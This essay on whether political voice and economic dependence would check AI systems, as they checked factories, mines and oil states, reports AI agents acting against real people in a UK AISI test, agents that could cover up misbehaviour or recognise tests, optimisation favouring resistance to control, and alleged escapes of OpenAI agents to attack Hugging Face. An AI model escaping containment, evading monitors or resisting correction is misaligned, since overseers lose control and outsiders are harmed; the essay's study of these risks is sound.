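Voters and unions have corrected the objectives of business owners in a similar way. The Clean Air Act in effect added smoke to the objectives of factory owners, and a union safety committee's power to close a dangerous section of a mine works like an off switch. These corrections were slow: American coal mine deaths peaked in 1907, but Congress did not require four inspections a year until 1969. People could tolerate some of this delay because a mine or a factory takes years to grow. An AI system that acted much faster would need correspondingly faster correction.

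Unlike a factory owner, the person in the model also cares about every good left out of the objective. An owner who gives no weight to the neighbours' sickness could revise the factory's targets every morning without making anyone healthier. Regular updates protect people only if someone who cares about their losses controls the updates, and political voice is one way to bring that about.

Voice can also supply information. Residents of a Victorian town could tell that their drains were foul without measuring wellbeing, though they were less reliable judges of harms that develop slowly or invisibly. This partly answers Neth's objection that choosing the right update requires measuring every good that matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do this.

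Neth's own suggestion requires less information. People would let a system optimise one proxy, stop it when life seemed to be getting worse, and try a better one. They would still have to notice harm that may appear late, work out whether the system had caused it, and be able to switch it off.

### Why growth does not show that such a system would be safe

The difference between growing economies and an AI system that nobody can correct can be set out as an argument:

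1. As economies grew, people who bore costs that firms and officials had ignored could often make them respond.
2. This pressure produced a substantial part of the gains in health, safety and clean air.
3. An AI system that none of the people it harms can correct would face no such pressure.
4. Those gains are therefore weak evidence that such a system would preserve what its objective leaves out.

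The claim about how much political pressure achieved is the easiest to dispute, because women's suffrage explains only a small part of the fall in American child mortality, and oil-rich autocracies cut infant deaths sharply while their citizens had little political voice. Someone who credits income and medical knowledge with nearly all the improvement could reject the argument, but would still have to explain how these would protect people from a system whose objective left them out. In the factory model, neither helped the residents when w was 0, unless the owners also gained.

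Even if the argument is right, it only removes a reason for reassurance and doesn't show that harm will follow. If patients in a drug trial turn out to have been taking a second medicine, their recovery is no longer good evidence that the first one works, though it still may. Similarly, an uncorrectable AI system might do no harm because its objective omits little that matters, or because it pursues that objective only mildly. Expecting harm requires further reasons, such as Neth's conditions.

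### Governments and corporations as optimisers

Growth is also weaker evidence than it first appears because no government has simply maximised output. In *JD Vance's Feared "Cult of Growth" Has Never Run America*, a reply to a book by Vice President JD Vance, Bourne (2026) looked at 17 bills since 2000 for which official forecasters had estimated the effect on GDP. Four passed, including one that the forecasters expected to reduce GDP in the long run. Of the 13 that failed, they expected nine to raise it. Bourne adds that a government devoted to GDP would admit far more immigrants, abolish most zoning and stop redistributing income.

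Seventeen bills are a small sample, but it is hard to deny the general point that nobody maximised output. If so, the record can't show either that hard optimisation is safe or that voters restrained a hard optimiser. Voters are probably part of the reason output wasn't maximised, since they defend their pensions and parks.

Smaller organisations come closer to the model. Coal companies pursued profit hard, and thousands of miners died each year before unions and inspectors gained power. Chinese local officials, whose promotion depended largely on growth for decades, oversaw areas with some of the world's dirtiest air. But incomes and life expectancy rose in China over the same period, so pursuing even this narrower objective did not ruin everything it left out.

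In an essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace objects that the standard argument for AI catastrophe would also apply to corporations. She anticipates three replies: corporations are not intelligent enough, they are not coherent enough, and they are "made of humans so can be somewhat reined in".

The reply from voice relies on the last of these differences, so it has to change the argument about AI, as Grace requires. A company's staff can refuse an order, strike or tell a newspaper what they know, and its victims can sue or vote for regulation. The revised argument is that a powerful optimiser with a bad objective is dangerous when the people it harms cannot correct it. This version avoids Grace's objection, but it no longer covers every advanced AI system with a flawed objective, and its defenders have to show that some systems will be beyond correction. Grace describes one way they might stay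 correctable. If AI systems own nothing, cannot vote and are widely distrusted, they might never gain much power.

Governments are a harder comparison than corporations, because they are more powerful and some have faced little correction. Chinese officials kept pursuing grain and steel targets during the famine around 1960, which fits the revised argument better than the record of corporations does. But the Chinese government still needed farmers and soldiers, and it eventually changed course.

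### Care for those who cannot apply pressure

People sometimes protect others who cannot force them to. Parents look after babies, who cannot vote or strike. In 1833 the British Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older children. Adult workers had campaigned for shorter hours, partly for their own sake, but few of them could vote. If an AI system cared about people as parents care about their children, it might protect them without being pressured to.

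Animals are a better test than children, because they never grow up to vote and no parent votes on their behalf. Britain made cruelty to cattle and horses a crime in 1822, when most British men had no vote. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, even though they could expect to pay more for food. Concern for others therefore influences law even without pressure from those the law protects.

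It has done much less for most farm animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and American federal law on humane slaughter does not cover poultry. Breeders have selected chickens for fast growth, with targets that largely left out the birds' pain, which is close to a real case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. When Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined British flocks, more than a quarter of the birds had trouble walking by about 40 days of age.

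Many of the people who buy this chicken would never hurt a pet. They do care about animals, but they also care about price, and their concern weakens when the suffering is out of sight. The treatment of animals supports the idea that an optimiser can protect the powerless without being pressured to, but it also suggests that mild concern is not enough when protection is expensive.

An AI system that gave people's losses full weight would behave like the factory's decision-maker with w = 1, whether or not anyone could complain. But its objective would then include those costs, so the question becomes whether developers can build such a system and tell whether they have succeeded.

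### Human feedback, complaints and the off switch

Developers already ask people what they want from AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare a model's possible answers. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model that scores answers, then train the first model to produce answers that score well. This is a little like voting, but whether it counts as political voice depends on what developers do when they disagree with the annotators.

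*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or hold authority to decide how the system should behave. Only annotators with authority can make a developer respond. Those who extend the designers' judgements are more like staff applying company policy, and designers may ignore the evidence that annotators provide.

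OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When choosing annotators, they generally preferred people who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time. In a study the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. Coyne interprets Anthropic's approach as a search for evidence rather than a transfer of power.

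He thinks annotators could hold some authority if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by them. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to meet the first condition in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They drew a panel of 145 annotators by lot, with quotas to match American adults on characteristics such as age, education and religion, and trained small language models only on the panel's preferences. These models did better than models trained on all the available annotators at following a set of principles written by a separate representative group of Americans.

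A representative panel makes feedback fairer, but the developer still decides whether to use one and whether to follow its judgments. A panel of Americans also leaves out people elsewhere whom the system affects. Annotators usually judge how good an answer is, so they may never learn of harm to someone outside the conversation. Neth adds that training on users' approval can make models flattering and deceptive, because users like the results.

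Users are in a stronger position than annotators because they can complain in public or leave. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days, after users complained that it flattered them excessively. The company later said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the problem. Complaining and leaving work best when the people harmed are customers. Someone defrauded or attacked by another person's AI agent has no subscription to cancel, though they may be able to sue.

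The power to shut a system down belongs mostly to whoever runs it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and introduced real-time monitoring. A public body that answers to elected ministers made these changes, but the people the agents had acted against had no power to shut them down themselves.

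### Detecting and correcting unwanted behaviour

Whoever holds the switch also has to know when to use it and still be able to do so. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is fairly reassuring about the present. He writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that the agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their logs and written reasoning. In one case at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. How well Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy works depends on how much a system can do in that time.

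Rein warns that monitoring helps only while agents cannot tamper with it. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, likewise concludes that current oversight methods largely work but depend on features of today's models that may not last. For example, many models reason in text that people can read, but future ones might reason entirely in unreadable internal states. Some models also already recognise tests and change their behaviour. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the features that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

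Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that hard optimisation itself makes AI systems harder to correct. Developers can never specify exactly what they want, and training never produces exactly what they specify. A system under strong pressure to score well does better if nobody interrupts it, so training tends to favour resistance to control. Since nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation becomes harmful, they call for a limit on it. Their argument depends on the disputed claim that very different goals all give a system reasons to preserve itself and gain capabilities. If it is right, an AI system differs from a factory owner in that the process that improves its performance would also weaken the means of correcting it.

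Results are more encouraging for failures that developers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

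The agents could do this because public benchmarks already measured each failure. A cost that nobody has thought to include in an objective is unlikely to have a benchmark either. The people who bear it may notice it first, and they would then have to persuade the developer to measure it.

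## Governments and companies that no longer need people's work

People could lose political voice even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. The West Virginia miners who went on strike in 1969 had power because mine owners needed their labour, and governments have long needed taxpayers and soldiers. A company or government that can get the same work from machines has less reason to listen to people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose their influence this way without any AI system seizing power.

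According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep enough people alive, healthy and educated. The researchers think this dependence matters more than deliberate control and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

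The factory model shows how the two protections, being needed for work and having a political voice, interact. Suppose b = 14 and k = 1, and the residents are also the factory's workers, so that each unit of sickness costs the owners 1 in lost work. Owners who care nothing for the residents choose an output of 7, and sickness is 24.5. Sickness is also 24.5 if the owners don't need the residents but have to give the residents' losses full weight (w = 1). With both protections it falls to about 11, and with neither it rises to 98. Replacing the workers with machines therefore does limited harm if the residents keep their political voice, but raises sickness ninefold if they lose that too.

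### How AI could end the dependence

Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do almost all mental work better and more cheaply, so companies that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't. Once employers and students expected this, they would invest less in training, which would make people still easier to replace. In one simplified scenario, wages rise for a time and then collapse shortly before automation is complete, so high wages would not prove that workers were secure.

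If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less money by neglecting its people's education and health. Even in dictatorships, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated police and armies would remove that check. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* makes a similar point about the United States, where soldiers and civil servants with their own values restrain the president. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might become too complicated for people to use without AI.

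The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep spreading such an idea without them. This matters for political voice because people usually have to learn about a harm and agree that it is one before they can organise against it.

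A government could replace lost wages with payments to everyone, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They distinguish two futures, and GDP could grow quickly in either. In one, people are comfortable but have little influence. In the other, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

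*Gradual Disempowerment* describes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how strong they are. Its argument also requires machines to replace people almost completely, in physical as well as mental work. If power stations still needed a few thousand human technicians, they could threaten to strike and might have more leverage than any union has today, though they might not use it to help everyone else.

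### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from oil or minerals, which requires little work from their people. Political scientists call these rentier states. Such countries tend to be poorer or worse governed than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that AI will have a similar effect on governments and companies, which would earn their money from AI and lose their financial reason to invest in people.

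Schools illustrate the incentive. Suppose educating a child costs the government $50,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $200,000, which the government taxes at 30 per cent. It collects $60,000, so even a government indifferent to children would fund schools. If AI reduces the extra earnings to $50,000, the government collects $15,000 and loses $35,000 on each child. It will then fund schools only if voters want them or its leaders care about children.

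Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares to oil's in other countries, the comparison with oil states would become more relevant.

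Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income. But countries with oil may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in some tests they became more democratic.

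Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, and Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth made dictatorships less likely to become democracies after that. This fits the idea that the effect depends on how much money reaches the ruler. But they chose where to divide the period after seeing the earlier results, which makes their finding less convincing than a prediction made in advance.

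Experiments have more directly tested one part of the argument, that taxation makes people demand more from their government. Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where the government randomly chose which neighbourhoods to visit to collect property tax. Residents of those neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third. In an Indonesian district, Laura Paler (2013) also found that taxation made people more willing to monitor their leaders. But people who learned how the government spent its outside income were also willing to act, so better information might partly replace taxation. Neither experiment shows that governments treated people better as a result.

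Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per person when Drago and Laine wrote. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for AI, since many of the countries likely to profit most from it are democracies. But Norway still needs its people to work and gets about 70 per cent of its government revenue from sources other than oil, so its example can't show how a democracy would fare if it no longer needed people's work.

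Dictatorships with oil also differ greatly from one another. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources, and each had a single ruler throughout.

| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
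|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a rebellion in the south. This fear may help explain why some oil-rich autocracies cut infant deaths sharply without elections, since a population that might rebel has a form of political voice. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI. A ruler who shares money out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

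The Gulf states also provide evidence against the idea that being useful protects people. Foreigners make up more than 90 per cent of Qatar's workforce, so its economy would stop without them. Yet they can't vote, and until reforms in 2020 most needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Qatari citizens do far less of the work but receive free health care and well-paid government jobs. Citizenship and closeness to the rulers have been worth more there than labour. However, Qatar can easily afford to be generous to its citizens because it has few of them and a great deal of gas.

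### Whether votes outlast usefulness

An adult citizen's vote counts the same whether or not anyone would pay for their work. Drago and Laine accept that powerful organisations care about people for two reasons: people bring in money, and people have the power to remove them. AI would directly reduce only the first. A majority of voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds even if none of them had a job.

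Pensioners are a precedent for people whose work is no longer needed. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich countries spend more on them than on almost any other group. They also vote at high rates. In the 2020 American presidential election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 to 74 reported voting, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24.

But pensioners paid taxes for decades, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive them. People who have never been able to work are a closer comparison. Supplemental Security Income, the American federal benefit for poor people who are old, blind or disabled, doesn't require a work record. In 2026 it paid an individual at most $994 a month, while the average retired worker received about $2,070 from Social Security, which does require one. Voters support people who have never worked, but less generously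 than retired workers, and the money comes largely from taxes on people who work.

Alaska shows that a government can cut a payment that doesn't depend on work, even when voters support it. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the amount set by the legal formula, because legislators had to approve the spending each year. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising full dividends. Voters have kept the dividend in place, but the legislature has usually approved less than the full amount.

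Legal rights can fail even while the people who hold them are economically needed. Southern US states stopped most Black men from voting for decades, although the Fifteenth Amendment remained in the Constitution and landowners depended heavily on Black labour. The federal government had largely stopped enforcing the amendment after 1877, which left Black southerners without a force willing to uphold it. AI might therefore matter less for its effect on jobs than for its effect on who controls the police and the army.

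If fear of revolution led elites to extend the vote, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue, automated security forces would remove their original reason for doing so. Rights can still last for other reasons. Politicians who win elections want to keep holding them, and courts and parties are built around them. Przeworski and Limongi found that wealth helps democracies survive, and AI could make countries much richer. But every democracy they studied also needed its people to work, so their finding can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of that need.

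People could also keep the vote but have less influence through it. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians might come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. Ministers would still answer to voters but would understand less of what their governments did. Votes can lose influence without any change in the law, as American women's did in the 1920s.

New legal checks could replace some of the old ones. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that important government AI systems go through a process like the Senate's approval of senior officials, so that Congress would not have to foresee every danger when it writes a law. Such a process would help only as long as the president obeyed Congress, and it is easiest to introduce while the government still relies on people who could refuse to cooperate.

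### Citizens with AI of their own

AI could make it easier for people to organise and to watch officials. In the Chinese experiment, volunteers had to file complaints about factories one by one. An AI system could read every plant's hourly emissions and report each violation within minutes. It could also help a worker without a union learn the safety rules and request an inspection. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates, which would represent people's interests in decisions too fast or complicated for them to follow.

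However, public complaints probably worked in China because officials took them as a sign that real people were angry. If software can produce a million complaints overnight, complaints will be weak evidence of anger, and officials may learn to ignore them. People might need a way to prove that a message comes from a real person, but that could make critics easier to identify. Governments can also use AI to find and discourage organisers.

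The balance probably depends on who controls the most capable systems. Drago and Laine want many people to have powerful AI of their own and oppose safety plans that would place AI under a single authority. Since wide access also helps criminals, they propose stronger defences first, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful and regard limits on AI's role as stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored the limits would gain an advantage. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

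### Pressure on AI developers in 2026

People are already using the older forms of political voice against AI companies. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's testing environment and took part in the attack, and the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, misled the public and created a public nuisance. The state still has to prove these allegations.

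Californians elect their attorney general, so Bonta speaks for some of the people such attacks could harm. He says OpenAI's agents also attacked government databases containing health information. But an attack through the internet can harm people in any state or country, and Bonta answers only to Californians. In September, he had joined a bipartisan coalition of 25 attorneys general who asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, which would cover more of the people at risk.

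AI companies' own employees have also asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. On 28 July, 1,134 of them signed an open letter making this request, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it hopes to contribute to the international work, in a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

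The signers would also suffer in any catastrophe, and a slowdown could cost them money. But most of them profit from AI development, and they don't represent people who might lose their jobs to it or be harmed by its accidents. Like the miners in 1969, they have influence because they are hard to replace. The letter is about AI systems taking over AI research, which the signers want to be able to slow. If it goes ahead, they may lose that influence.

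In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators into their companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, and control the pace of the most advanced AI more generally. He opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Amodei runs one of the companies the law would restrict, so he would bear some of the burden of the rules, but the harm from having no rules would fall mostly on other people.

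In August, Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, had accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. After the November essay, Sacks objected to a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) notes that leading models use about 100 times as many, so the rules could reach much smaller developers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the largest companies already have the lawyers and security staff that a complicated approval process would require. Sacks's objection draws attention to the developers who would have to pay to comply, but he doesn't represent the people whom unsafe AI would harm.

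*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue for harm a product has caused, than on government approval. Liability gives some power to the people harmed, but it works poorly when they can't trace the harm to its source or when the damage exceeds what the company owns. If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't pay more than it has.

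Far more of the people who would lose out can vote in American elections than work for any one company, though foreigners can't vote. One interviewee in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought voters had shown in the November midterm elections that they were "unhappy about AI". Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for legislation. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.
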